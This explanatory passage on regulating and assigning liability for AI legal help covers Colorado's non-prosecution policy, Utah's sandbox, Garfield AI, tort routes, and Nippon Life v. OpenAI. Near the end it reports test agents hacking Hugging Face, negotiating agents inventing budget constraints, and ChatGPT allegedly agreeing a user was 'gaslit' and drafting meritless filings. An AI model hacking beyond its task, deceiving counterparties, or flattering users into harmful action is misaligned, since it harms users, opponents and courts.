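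One worry about relaxing the rules is that richer people would keep their lawyers while poorer people got a volunteer or an app that accepts no liability. In December 2024, a federal judge dismissing a similar case by two North Carolina paralegals wrote that clients of lawyers benefit from training, oversight and confidentiality, and have recourse if something goes wrong. Legislators might also find it easier to cut legal aid if they could refer people to a chatbot.

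Supporters reply that poorer people already get less legal help. Carolina Journal's *NC paralegals explain free-speech lawsuit in 4th Circuit brief* reports the paralegals' figures for North Carolina: one legal aid lawyer for every 7,500 residents, and 86% of low-income families' civil legal needs unmet. NCSC also cites decades of research showing that trained non-lawyers can be competent and effective in specific areas of law. That research is about people, so it doesn't show whether software can do the same. Researchers can test whether AI help is better than none, but its effect on legal aid budgets depends on politics and is much harder to predict.

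### People who could have found a lawyer

The argument that AI legal help is better than nothing does not apply to Graciela Dela Torre, who had lawyers. According to Nippon Life, she gave ChatGPT her correspondence with her attorney, asked whether she had been "gaslit", and fired her attorneys after it agreed that she had. An agent could do similar harm less dramatically if it made a tenant feel prepared enough to skip a free legal clinic.

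A tool can reduce this risk by referring people elsewhere. Upsolve's guide tells volunteers to suggest a lawyer to anyone who wants to make a claim against the collector. But referrals work only if someone can take the case. Udo-Okon already refers people to outside agencies, and they have reported long waiting lists and help that often comes too late.

How often AI replaces a lawyer probably varies by type of case. Few people sued over debts have a lawyer to replace. People with injury claims often do, because lawyers take those cases for a share of the winnings, so an AI agent that persuaded them to go without one could cost them a lot of money.

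### Costs to opponents and courts

The argument that imperfect help is better than none is based only on the user's gains and losses. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre used ChatGPT to write a subpoena and more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. The filings included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of the company's lawyers. Both Nippon Life and the judges had to deal with these filings.

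Supporters can reply that courts should deal with bad filings and leave the tools alone. NCSC says a Colorado appeals court declined to punish a self-represented litigant for invented citations but warned that it might punish invented citations in future. A federal court in Maine required a litigant to confirm in every future filing that the citations were accurate. These measures work better against false citations, which a clerk can check in minutes, than against a large number of plausible but hopeless filings, each of which somebody has to read.

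Some of the extra cost also comes from the law working as intended, since default judgments are cheap only because nobody has to prove or examine the debt. Whether AI help is worth its cost to others therefore depends on how many of the additional filings have merit, and the answer may be quite different for defendants in debt cases than for people starting lawsuits. Defending AI help on grounds of liberty still requires answering this question, because people who choose to rely on a chatbot can accept the risk for themselves but not for their opponents.

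## The case for permitting AI legal help under conditions

A state can let companies offer AI legal help on conditions, watch what happens to the people who use it, and write a permanent rule later. This falls between requiring a licence and leaving the tools unregulated. Supporters accept that most users have no lawyer to turn to, but think some mistakes are too serious to leave to a company's own judgement.

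Colorado was the first state to try this through its enforcement policy. In September 2025 the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces Colorado's broad rule against legal software, adopted a non-prosecution policy. A subcommittee had worked on the problem for a year and a half, first trying to rewrite the definition of the unauthorized practice of law. Jessica Yates, who runs the office, said in ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* that the policy is for people who represent themselves, for example against a landlord or an insurer. The office plans to evaluate it after three years.

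The Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research organisation at the University of Denver, supports this approach. In *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*, it argues that rule changes can take years and often meet opposition, while a non-prosecution policy lets a state experiment and gather data first.

### Colorado's conditions

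A company does not have to apply for protection. The office will generally not act against it for the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) if it meets every condition, but can if it breaks one. Bednarz and colleagues reproduce the policy in their toolkit and explain the reasons for each condition. Jessica Bednarz, who works at IAALS, also sat on the Colorado subcommittee.

The policy excludes any matter in which the law allows adult imprisonment or juvenile detention, and any matter that may involve a child's safety or end someone's custody or parental rights. In these cases a company may not even choose a form for the user. A minority of the subcommittee objected that people in such cases badly need help and that the other conditions would protect them. Debt and eviction cases are generally covered, and immigration cases seem to be too, although one regulator at a later workshop wanted to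 exclude them because of the notario frauds.

A lawyer must either supervise the service or act as a compliance officer. The subcommittee thought accurate legal help needed legal expertise, and that the office could act more easily against a provider that had a lawyer involved. But the policy only promises not to prosecute, so the service may still count as practising law without a licence, and a lawyer who helps run it could be breaking professional rules. Bednarz and colleagues say lawyers in this position need further guidance.

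The company must tell users that it is not a lawyer, a licensed paraprofessional or a law firm, though it may truthfully describe any lawyer's part in the service. It must also explain who can see the information users type in. Users must then acknowledge that they are not getting legal advice from a lawyer and accept the privacy terms.

Companies may not advertise deceptively, promise a particular legal result or describe their services as equal to a lawyer's. They may not present themselves to others as representing the user, or tell the user to hide the company's involvement. They must refund customers for work they do not finish, as lawyers in Colorado must.

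The conditions on errors are looser. A company must take reasonable steps to avoid mistakes, invented cases and false evidence and to warn users about them, and it must not knowingly let users abuse the courts. It loses protection if it directly harms a customer through gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate conduct, or if a customer loses legal rights and the company had not taken reasonable steps to warn of that risk.

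Suppose an app drafts an answer to a debt lawsuit and leaves out the defence that the collector sued too late. Under Colorado's policy, the company would probably keep its protection if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent errors and had warned the user that a missing defence might be lost for good. The policy requires care and warnings but sets no level of accuracy. It does not define reasonable steps, though a company that had never measured how often its drafts omit a defence might struggle to show that it took them.

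### Agents that act in the user's name

The policy's ban on representing users to third parties matters most for AI agents. Kikoff's voice agent, which phones debt collectors and bargains with them, would probably fall outside the policy, because negotiating someone's debt presumably counts as representing them. SoloSuit has a better argument that it qualifies, since the user chooses the amount and the company passes it on. A voice agent that phones an insurer to ask about an appeal is somewhere in between.

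Bednarz and colleagues explain that the condition is meant to make users understand that no lawyer is representing them. Its wording goes further, because it leaves a service that negotiates unprotected even when the user knows the negotiator is software. Caution about negotiation still makes sense because a signed settlement is hard to reverse. A narrower rule could let an agent exchange offers if it identified itself as software and the user approved the terms before they became binding.

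Under the present wording, a company can safely automate drafting a letter but takes a legal risk if its agent makes the phone call. A company that falls outside the policy is in the same position as before September 2025, though the office will not necessarily sue.

### True claims that forfeit protection

Colorado's advertising condition is stricter than the FTC's order against DoNotPay, which allows the company to compare its service to a lawyer's if it can support the comparison. Colorado makes no exception for true, well-supported claims. Even if independent lawyers graded 500 of a company's debt answers and found them as good as those from local law firms, the company would lose its protection if it advertised its service as equal to a lawyer's.

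One practical advantage of the strict rule is that the office can enforce it by reading a website, without testing anything. It may also suit a market where few companies could support such a claim. But it gives companies less reason to run a serious comparison, and it keeps the results from customers. The subcommittee recognised that these tools will sometimes do better than a lawyer, and adopted the required disclaimer as a compromise. A company could perhaps publish its test scores without using the word "equal", but the policy does not make clear whether that is allowed.

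In the ABA Journal article, Bednarz named Courtroom5 as the kind of platform the policy could help. But Courtroom5 advertises a comparison with attorneys, and if the office read that as a claim to equal a lawyer, the policy would not cover the company, however good its service was.

The condition also covers only advertising, so if an agent tells a user during a conversation that its draft is as good as a lawyer's, the office would have to rely on the general requirement to take reasonable steps against errors.

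### The toolkit for other states

Bednarz and colleagues published their toolkit in September 2026 with the Duke Center on Law & Technology, after consulting more than 250 people, including lawyers, regulators and software companies. It offers a menu of 16 components, 12 of them from Colorado. The other four would require companies to do the following:

- carry insurance
- send users to a professional when the tool is not good enough for their case
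- correct faults within a set period, in return for a chance to avoid prosecution
- warn and help existing users if the service has to close

Sending users elsewhere would address a weakness in Colorado's policy, which lets a company warn people about a risk and then carry on. Giving companies a chance to correct faults is more debatable. It could encourage them to report errors, but someone whose answer is due on Friday gains nothing from a repair the following month. The toolkit therefore suggests taking immediate temporary measures where harm is continuing and preserving users' claims for harm already done.

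The toolkit's general principles encourage regular testing and discourage making users waive their right to damages, but neither provision is among the 16 components. A state could adopt every component and still allow a company to launch an agent without testing it on any realistic cases. Such tests are possible. Bednarz and colleagues mention a family-law chatbot that reached only 60% accuracy and was too unreliable to release.

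### Utah's sandbox

Utah's sandbox, which opened in 2020, was meant to produce the data that Colorado's policy does not require. A company applies, staff and a volunteer board review its plans, and the Utah Supreme Court decides whether to authorise it. Authorised companies report regularly on their services. The state classifies services by how much lawyers are involved and audits those with less involvement.

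Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 105 applications, 51 authorised companies and 76,216 services by January 2024. Customers had made 14 complaints. Nine of them, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged one of the three harms that the state tracks: a wrong legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights, or the purchase of an unnecessary service. The evaluation also gives a rate of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints, not 14. It puts complaints below 0.01% of services, but 14 complaints would be almost 0.02%.

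Even the correct rate is very low, but complaints are a poor measure of legal quality. A customer whose will is invalid may die without finding out, and wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service for much of the sandbox's first two years. The state had completed only three audits, which found no substantial harm and at least satisfactory work, but that is too few to support a conclusion about dozens of companies. IAALS also had a stake in the result, because Utah built the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS had published. Cornett and colleagues openly acknowledge that data on quality were extremely limited.

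The figures are even less informative about AI. About four-fifths of the services fell into a category that combined work by lawyers and their employees with documents that software completed with a lawyer involved, so nobody can separate the software's record from the lawyers'. The one authorised company that planned to work with little or no lawyer involvement never launched, so the sandbox has no results for the kind of independent agent that most worries supporters of licensing.

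In August 2026 a working group of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform drafted a frank account of the sandbox's problems in *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). The sandbox opened before generative AI was available to the public, and when capable systems arrived, people used them without waiting for Utah to authorise anyone. For most of its life the sandbox had two full-time employees and no technical specialists. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had five staff for three companies, and consulted therapists before it approved a therapy app. Close supervision is evidently possible, but a state seems unlikely to pay for it across hundreds of legal apps.

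### Licensed businesses in Arizona and England

Since 2021 Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms, which most states forbid. The state licenses each of these firms with its supreme court's approval. Applicants must disclose their owners and plans and appoint a compliance lawyer, and the state can discipline the firm or revoke its licence. A software company could therefore own a law firm whose lawyers use an AI agent. But the licence covers the business and does not certify the agent, and the firm still needs authorised people to practise law.

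The Solicitors Regulation Authority came closer to approving an AI service when it authorised Garfield AI in England. The approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette. The regulator examined how the firm would check its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and control invented output. It also required closer oversight during the launch. Like all regulated law firms, Garfield must carry insurance.

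Because Garfield is a licensed law firm, it can do more than Colorado's policy allows an unlicensed provider to do, in return for much more scrutiny. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* describes a system that assesses whether a claim is valid, sends the first letters, drafts and submits court forms, and can help with settlement negotiations.

Garfield also does a narrower job than an agent for tenants or debtors would. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. A creditor usually has years to bring a claim and decides when to start, while a debtor may have two weeks to respond. Even an excellent record would therefore be little evidence of how an AI agent would perform for the people Garfield's clients sue, some of whom will have no lawyer.

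### A safe harbour based on notices

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions, so it gives companies more certainty than a promise not to prosecute. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who specialises in legal ethics, proposes one modelled on the Texas software exemption. He told the ABA Journal that AI provides legal information, not advice, but he thinks companies need a clear exemption because they are uncertain about this. A draft report from the New York City Bar proposes a similar safe harbour, according to the Utah committee's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026).

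The Utah working group drafted a rule along these lines. It would permit "legal services through technology-based tools" if the provider conspicuously told users three things:

- the tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same service as a human lawyer
- what users tell it is not confidential and could be used in litigation
- it can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed person

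Utah's draft rule covers every type of case and requires no testing or data. Its drafters had not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement. Utah's definition of practising law includes negotiating and filing documents for someone else, so the rule, read literally, would allow an agent to do both after showing a notice. Colorado and Utah would then treat the same negotiating agent in opposite ways. Utah would also require a provider to deny that its service matches a lawyer's, even if the provider had good evidence that the service did.

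The working group's description of Texas and Colorado as recent examples of its model is misleading. The Texas exemption dates from 1999, and Colorado expressly declined to create a safe harbour and requires much more than notices.

The approaches differ in what they check, and in who can stop a harmful service.

| Approach | Checked before launch | Monitored afterwards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
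| Colorado's policy | Nothing by the regulator; a lawyer must be involved | No required reports; complaints | Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, through civil action |
| IAALS and Duke toolkit | Testing encouraged but not among the components | Complaints and voluntary data | Whichever regulator adopts it |
| Utah's sandbox | Application and business model | Regular reports, complaints, some audits | Utah Supreme Court and its sandbox staff |
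| Arizona's licensed businesses | Owners, plans and compliance lawyer | Compliance lawyer and professional discipline | Arizona Supreme Court and its disciplinary system |
| Utah's draft safe harbour | Nothing | Nothing specific | UPL enforcers if notices are missing; consumer authorities or courts otherwise |
| Garfield AI in England | Firm's safeguards, including quality checks | Firm's solicitors and the SRA, more closely at launch | SRA |

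### Thin protection for companies

Colorado's promise binds only the office that made it. A company cannot use the policy as a defence if a customer or an opponent sues, and a future head of the office could withdraw it. Most states also treat the unauthorised practice of law as a crime, so a similar policy there would need the prosecutors' agreement. Bednarz and colleagues accept that some companies may stay out of a market where this is their only protection.

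Differences between states make the problem worse. A company that meets every condition in Colorado could face a UPL case over the same version of its app in another state. Sateesh Nori, whose organisation built tools that help New York tenants with poor housing conditions and lost deposits, told the Utah committee in May 2026 that New York's chatbot bill might force both tools to close. If every state wrote its own conditions, a small charity would need 50 legal opinions to operate nationwide. The toolkit proposes a common set of components, but Utah's draft rule already differs from Colorado's policy in how it treats lawyers, excluded cases and negotiation.

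Some workshop participants complained that regulators leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone while threatening small legal companies. Bednarz and colleagues regard general chatbots as riskier than purpose-built legal tools, yet the conditions mainly influence companies that already fear prosecution. The policy may still help if it brings better tools to market and people choose them, but nobody has shown that yet.

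### Monitoring and supervision in practice

The promise to gather data is the weakest part of Colorado's approach. Companies do not have to register, report how many people they help or disclose errors, so the office may reach its three-year evaluation without knowing which tools operated under the policy. The toolkit advises states to collect baseline data before a policy starts. Colorado could add a modest requirement that each company notify the office, keep a sample of its documents, and let the office inspect them. That would cost much less than a sandbox, and independent lawyers could then look for the errors that users miss.

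Supervision can also be nominal. Colorado's policy leaves "lawyer involvement" largely undefined, and a compliance officer might check the privacy notice and never read a court document. Thorough review is expensive: a lawyer who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 drafts would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Workshop participants warned that this cost could make the tools unaffordable for the people they are meant to help. Reviewing a random sample, and every document of the riskiest kinds, would be cheaper, but states would have to put that requirement in writing.

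Garfield shows how far accountability for legal work can be separated from review of it. In June 2026 the firm won a trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. This appears to be the HR consultant's case that news reports described in conflicting ways. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Garfield prepared the witness statements and trial bundle. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work. If that is right, the client's approval was the main human check on each document, and clients generally cannot judge legal work.

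The SRA can still hold Garfield's solicitors responsible for what the firm sends out, which gives them a reason to build a reliable system even if they do not read every page. The firm has enough people to do some checking, since Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* puts its team at about 15, including four solicitors and a barrister. But the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names one person, Philip Young, as head of both legal practice and finance. It lists only general licence conditions, without the ban on proposing case law or the rule that clients approve each step, so an outsider cannot tell from the register whether Garfield would need permission to drop those safeguards.

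## The case for making providers pay for losses

If every provider had to pay for the losses its mistakes caused, it would have a financial reason to check its work, and regulators might not need to watch firms like Garfield so closely. Users could also recover losses that the FTC's order against DoNotPay did not cover. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI companies should bear the costs of the risks they create, and that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

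### A missed deadline

In an invented example, a tenant pays $20 a month for an AI agent that offers to handle eviction cases. Her landlord sues for two months' rent, which she withheld because the heating had failed all winter, a defence that many states accept. She sends the agent photos of the court papers, and it tells her it will file her answer by the 20th, but the answer was due on the 12th. The court enters a default judgment, and a sheriff's deputy removes her from the apartment. Moving and storage cost her $2,000, and a similar apartment costs $400 a month more, so after a year she has lost $6,800.

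Her best first step is to ask the court to set aside the judgment. Judges can usually do this if a defendant had a good excuse and has a plausible defence, though some may consider trusting an app a poor excuse. If the judge refuses, she can try to recover her money from the company in several ways.

| Route | What she must prove | Must she show she would have won the eviction case? |
|---|---|---|
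| Contract | The company promised to file on time and did not | Yes, to recover more than her fees |
| Misrepresentation | The company carelessly gave her a false date, and she reasonably relied on it | Yes |
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care and fell short of it | Yes |
| Lawyer's standard of care | The company took on legal work and did it less carefully than a competent lawyer would | Yes |
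| Product liability | The agent is a product with a defect, and she suffered a kind of harm that these rules cover | Yes |
| Agency law | The agent committed a wrong while acting for the company | Depends on the wrong |
| Duty of loyalty | The company owed her loyalty and put its own interests first | Not to recover what the company gained |

### Proving that she would have won

Lawyers call this requirement the "case within a case". The court hearing her claim against the company has to decide how an eviction trial that never happened would have ended. The judge might have believed her about the heating, or might have reduced the rent and evicted her anyway.

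In most American courts, a client suing over a lost $6,800 claim has to show that she would more likely than not have won it. If her chance was 60%, she recovers the whole $6,800, but if it was 40%, she recovers nothing. English courts can value the lost chance when a solicitor misses a deadline, so a 40% chance would be worth about $2,700.

Few tenants could afford to prove any of this. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would earn under $2,300, so a tenant would probably have to sue in small claims court without one, perhaps with help from another AI agent. Tenants could not easily sue together, because each would have had a different defence, and many software contracts forbid group claims.

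These obstacles also weaken the company's incentive to be careful. If the agent missed the deadline for 100 tenants who each lost $6,800, their losses would total $680,000. If half of them could have won their original cases, and one in ten of those successfully sued the company, it would pay $34,000. It might find that cheaper than checking the filing rules of 50 states.

### Promises and false statements

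The tenant has a simple contract claim if the company promised to file her answer, but its terms of service probably limit what she can recover. Consumer software terms usually cap liability, often at the fees the customer has paid, and disclaim any promise about quality. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI relies on similar terms, arguing that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

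Courts enforce many contract terms that limit a provider's liability, though usually not against fraud and often not against gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's supreme court refused to let a hospital make patients sign away the right to sue for negligence, partly because the patients needed the service and had no power to bargain. A tenant with a week to answer a lawsuit could make the same argument. Ethics rules in most states already forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client, but these rules don't apply to software companies. Lawmakers could extend the restriction to those companies without changing anything else about how they sell legal software.

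A claim for misrepresentation is based on a false statement rather than a contract. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts a well-known example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

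The tenant's claim would be harder. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, but calculating hers would mean estimating how a trial would have gone. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own rules, while the tenant's agent was describing a court's, and the deadline was probably printed on the papers she photographed. The company would say that she should have read them. She could reply that she was paying the agent to do so, and that reply is strong if the company advertised that the agent would handle her case. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that *Moffatt* does not bind American courts, but consider it a sign of how hard it is for organisations to disown their chatbots.

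### Carelessness

Negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and damage to property. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship, and nearly all the tenant's losses are financial.

Courts have made exceptions for legal work, including work by people without a licence. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a California notary drafted a will but did not have it properly witnessed. The will failed, and the woman who should have inherited everything received an eighth of the estate. California's supreme court made the notary pay her the difference, and took into account that he was practising law without a licence. The licensing rules could help the tenant in the same way, even though most of them were not written to compensate anyone. Her case would still be harder to prove than Biakanja's, because the will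 would certainly have been valid if it had been properly witnessed.

A tougher version of the claim would hold the company to a lawyer's standard. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires anyone who takes on professional work to show the ordinary skill of that profession, unless they have represented that they have more or less. A company that advertises its agent as doing a lawyer's work therefore invites comparison with a lawyer, while one that clearly states its agent's limits has a better argument for a lower standard. Courts could apply the same reasoning to the agent's own statements, such as telling the tenant that it has checked the local rules.

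A lawyer who misses a filing deadline has clearly been careless, so this standard would make that fault easy to prove. It would be much harder to apply when an agent files on time but leaves out one of several possible defences, because competent lawyers disagree about which defences are worth raising.

Disclaimers may protect companies less against negligence claims than against contract claims. Ayres and Balkin write that a warning does not excuse a company from taking reasonable care in design. They also expect companies to test their systems thoroughly and keep updating them. Their examples are defamation and copyright, so applying these duties to missed deadlines extends their argument, though in a fairly natural way.

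### Defective products

Under product liability, the tenant would not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless about a particular date. She would have to identify a defect in the agent, such as a design that calculated deadlines without asking users to confirm them with the court, and show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service. A 1991 case reflects this approach. Two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. A deadline calculator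 seems closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia.

Courts have become more willing to apply product liability rules to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let several claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design that had harmed a user's mental health. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* presents that verdict, and a $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico the day before, as models for lawsuits over unlicensed legal advice.

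All these cases concerned harm to people's health or safety. Product liability has always covered such harm but generally does not cover purely financial loss. This may be why users who sue over professional advice from ChatGPT tend to complain of medical harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. A tenant who was evicted in midwinter and caught pneumonia might have a better product claim than one who found a room the same night but lost far more money.

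Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Gervais and Nay think it fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot writes its own replies. If courts agree, the law would not protect a company whose agent invented a deadline.

### European product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service.

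However, the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A European tenant in the same position could use it to claim for a diagnosable illness caused by the eviction, but not for removal costs or higher rent. For those she would have to rely on her own country's contract and negligence law.

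In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people with fault-based claims by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. It still would not have presumed that the tenant had a winning case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, though Gervais and Nay date the withdrawal to early 2024.

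### Acting for the user

Agency law makes a principal, the person who appoints an agent, responsible for what the agent does within its authority. Gervais and Nay argue that this already settles many questions about AI. A business that gives an AI system broad freedom to negotiate should bear the risk of what the system agrees to, as it would with an employee.

This rule can work against people who use legal agents, because the agent is acting for them. The landlord and the court would treat a late answer as the tenant's own. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injured man's lawsuit because his lawyer had missed a conference, reasoning that the man had chosen the lawyer. A client can at least sue the lawyer. The tenant can't sue software, and would have to persuade a court that the agent was also acting for the company that trained it, instructed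 it and earned money from its work.

Negotiating agents may also make their users liable for false statements. In one experiment, Gervais and Nay had AI agents negotiate software licences with each other in 100 simulated sessions, and the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints. According to Gervais and Nay, principals are generally responsible for such statements if the agent was acting within its authority. If an agent falsely told a debt collector that its user had no savings, the collector might be able to undo the settlement and blame the user, who may never have known what the agent said.

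### Loyalty

Ayres and Balkin would hold a company to the highest standard of care if its AI does work that normally carries a duty of loyalty, as lawyers' work does. A user would have to show that the company owed this duty and put its own interests first, for example by building an agent that recommended settlements because the company took a share of them. Courts can then make the company hand over what it earned, without requiring proof that the user would have done better at trial (the "case within a case"). Loyalty is the only route in the table that could avoid the need for that proof.

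The tenant's missed deadline was an accident, so it was not disloyal in itself. But lawyers must also tell a current client when they have made a serious mistake. If the company had the same duty, it would have to warn her as soon as it knew the deadline had passed, while a judge might still set aside the judgment. A tenant about to lose her home would probably benefit more from that warning than from a damages claim two years later.

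### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the leading lawsuit over legal help from a chatbot, the user's opponent, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026. The complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) gives only one side's account.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for the logistics company Nippon Express USA, whose disability insurance came from Nippon Life. She claimed disability benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and the insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued in December 2022. On 2 January 2024 the two sides settled, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

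According to the complaint, she asked her lawyer in January 2025 to reopen the case, he refused, and she fired her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed that the refusal was gaslighting. ChatGPT then drafted a motion arguing that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms.

She filed the motion on 22 January. The judge denied it on 13 February, finding that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen a lawsuit. By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The figures in the complaint add up to almost 90 documents across the two cases, including a subpoena that gave the insurer five days to produce surveillance records in a case that was already closed. According to the complaint, responding cost about $300,000.

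Nippon Life makes three legal claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI must have known about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon Life says ChatGPT knew because she described the agreement to it.
- **Abuse of process.** Someone must have used a legal procedure improperly for an ulterior purpose. Nippon Life says that Dela Torre filed papers out of revenge and that OpenAI helped her do it.
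- **Unlicensed practice of law.** Nippon Life says that ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

It asks for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

The interference claim has an obvious weakness. By Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that nobody had to induce her. Nippon Life's best reply is that her lawyer was telling her to stop, and ChatGPT gave her a reason to ignore him and the means to continue. Nippon Life argues in its complaint that someone with no legal training and injured hands could not have filed so many documents alone.

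Abuse of process looks easier because, as *The Case Was Settled but ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* notes, the court would not have to decide whether a chatbot can practise law. That analysis suggests it would be enough for OpenAI's system to have foreseeably produced meritless filings. But the complaint describes liability for people who "knowingly" took part, so Nippon Life probably still has to show what OpenAI knew.

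Nippon Life bases its licensing claim on the Attorney Act, which began as a rule for individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practising law the more obvious choice, but the insurer did not use it.

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her cases was the right person to decide whether her arguments were proper. OpenAI's description of how ChatGPT works closely matches one in Nippon Life's complaint, so it is harder for the insurer to dispute.

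Nippon Life replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that the maker of a tool is responsible for it. It says that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited to the court OpenAI's report on agents that had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as inferring facts to reach it, which Nippon Life thinks contradicts OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a word predictor.

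The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's request by early December.

Even if Nippon Life wins, people like the tenant may not benefit. Making a provider compensate its users gives it a reason to do good work for them, but making it compensate their opponents might lead it to refuse to help anyone challenge a settlement, including people who signed because the other side lied to them. For this reason, lawyers generally owe no duty of care to their client's opponent, although the opponent can sue a lawyer who deliberately abuses the courts. Judges can also deal with bad filings directly, by rejecting them or restricting the person who makes them. They dealt with Dela Torre's motion in three weeks.

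### Whether an AI agent can intend anything

Nippon Life cites Gervais and Nay to show that a court can find intent in what an AI system does. They argue that the law has never required proof of an inner mental state, because courts infer intent from conduct and a corporation can commit a crime although it has no mind. They would attribute AI systems' conduct to the people and companies behind them rather than make the systems legal persons.

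Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments, one of which is the negotiation test. In the other, they told an AI agent to build server software with a login system, then sabotaged its work with missing components, blocked files and corrupted settings. The agent never switched to a different goal in 50 attempts. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach. They compare this to the way a human defendant's persistence despite obstacles helps to prove purpose.

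OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. This is a weak general account of the law, because tort law often treats people as intending results they knew were practically certain. The argument is stronger on the facts of this case. The agents in the experiments pursued goals that someone had given them, and if ChatGPT persistently pursued any goal, it was Dela Torre's goal of reopening her case. That does not show that ChatGPT wanted her to break a contract, let alone that OpenAI did. The agent in the server experiment also worked alone, while Dela Torre read, signed and filed the documents.

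The experiments are also limited as evidence. They used simulated tasks and did not test any system's legal advice. Gervais and Nay disclose that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance.

Ayres and Balkin think today's AI systems have no intentions, but that companies should not escape liability as a result. Where a human's liability would depend on intent, they would mostly have courts judge whether the company designed and ran its system reasonably. When a court must find intent, they would have it presume that the system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under this approach, it would hardly matter whether ChatGPT can intend anything. The tenant's claims mostly don't depend on intent anyway, because a company can be liable for a careless mistake.

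### California's law and pending bills

California has abolished a related defence. Since 1 January 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46 (enacted as AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with one.

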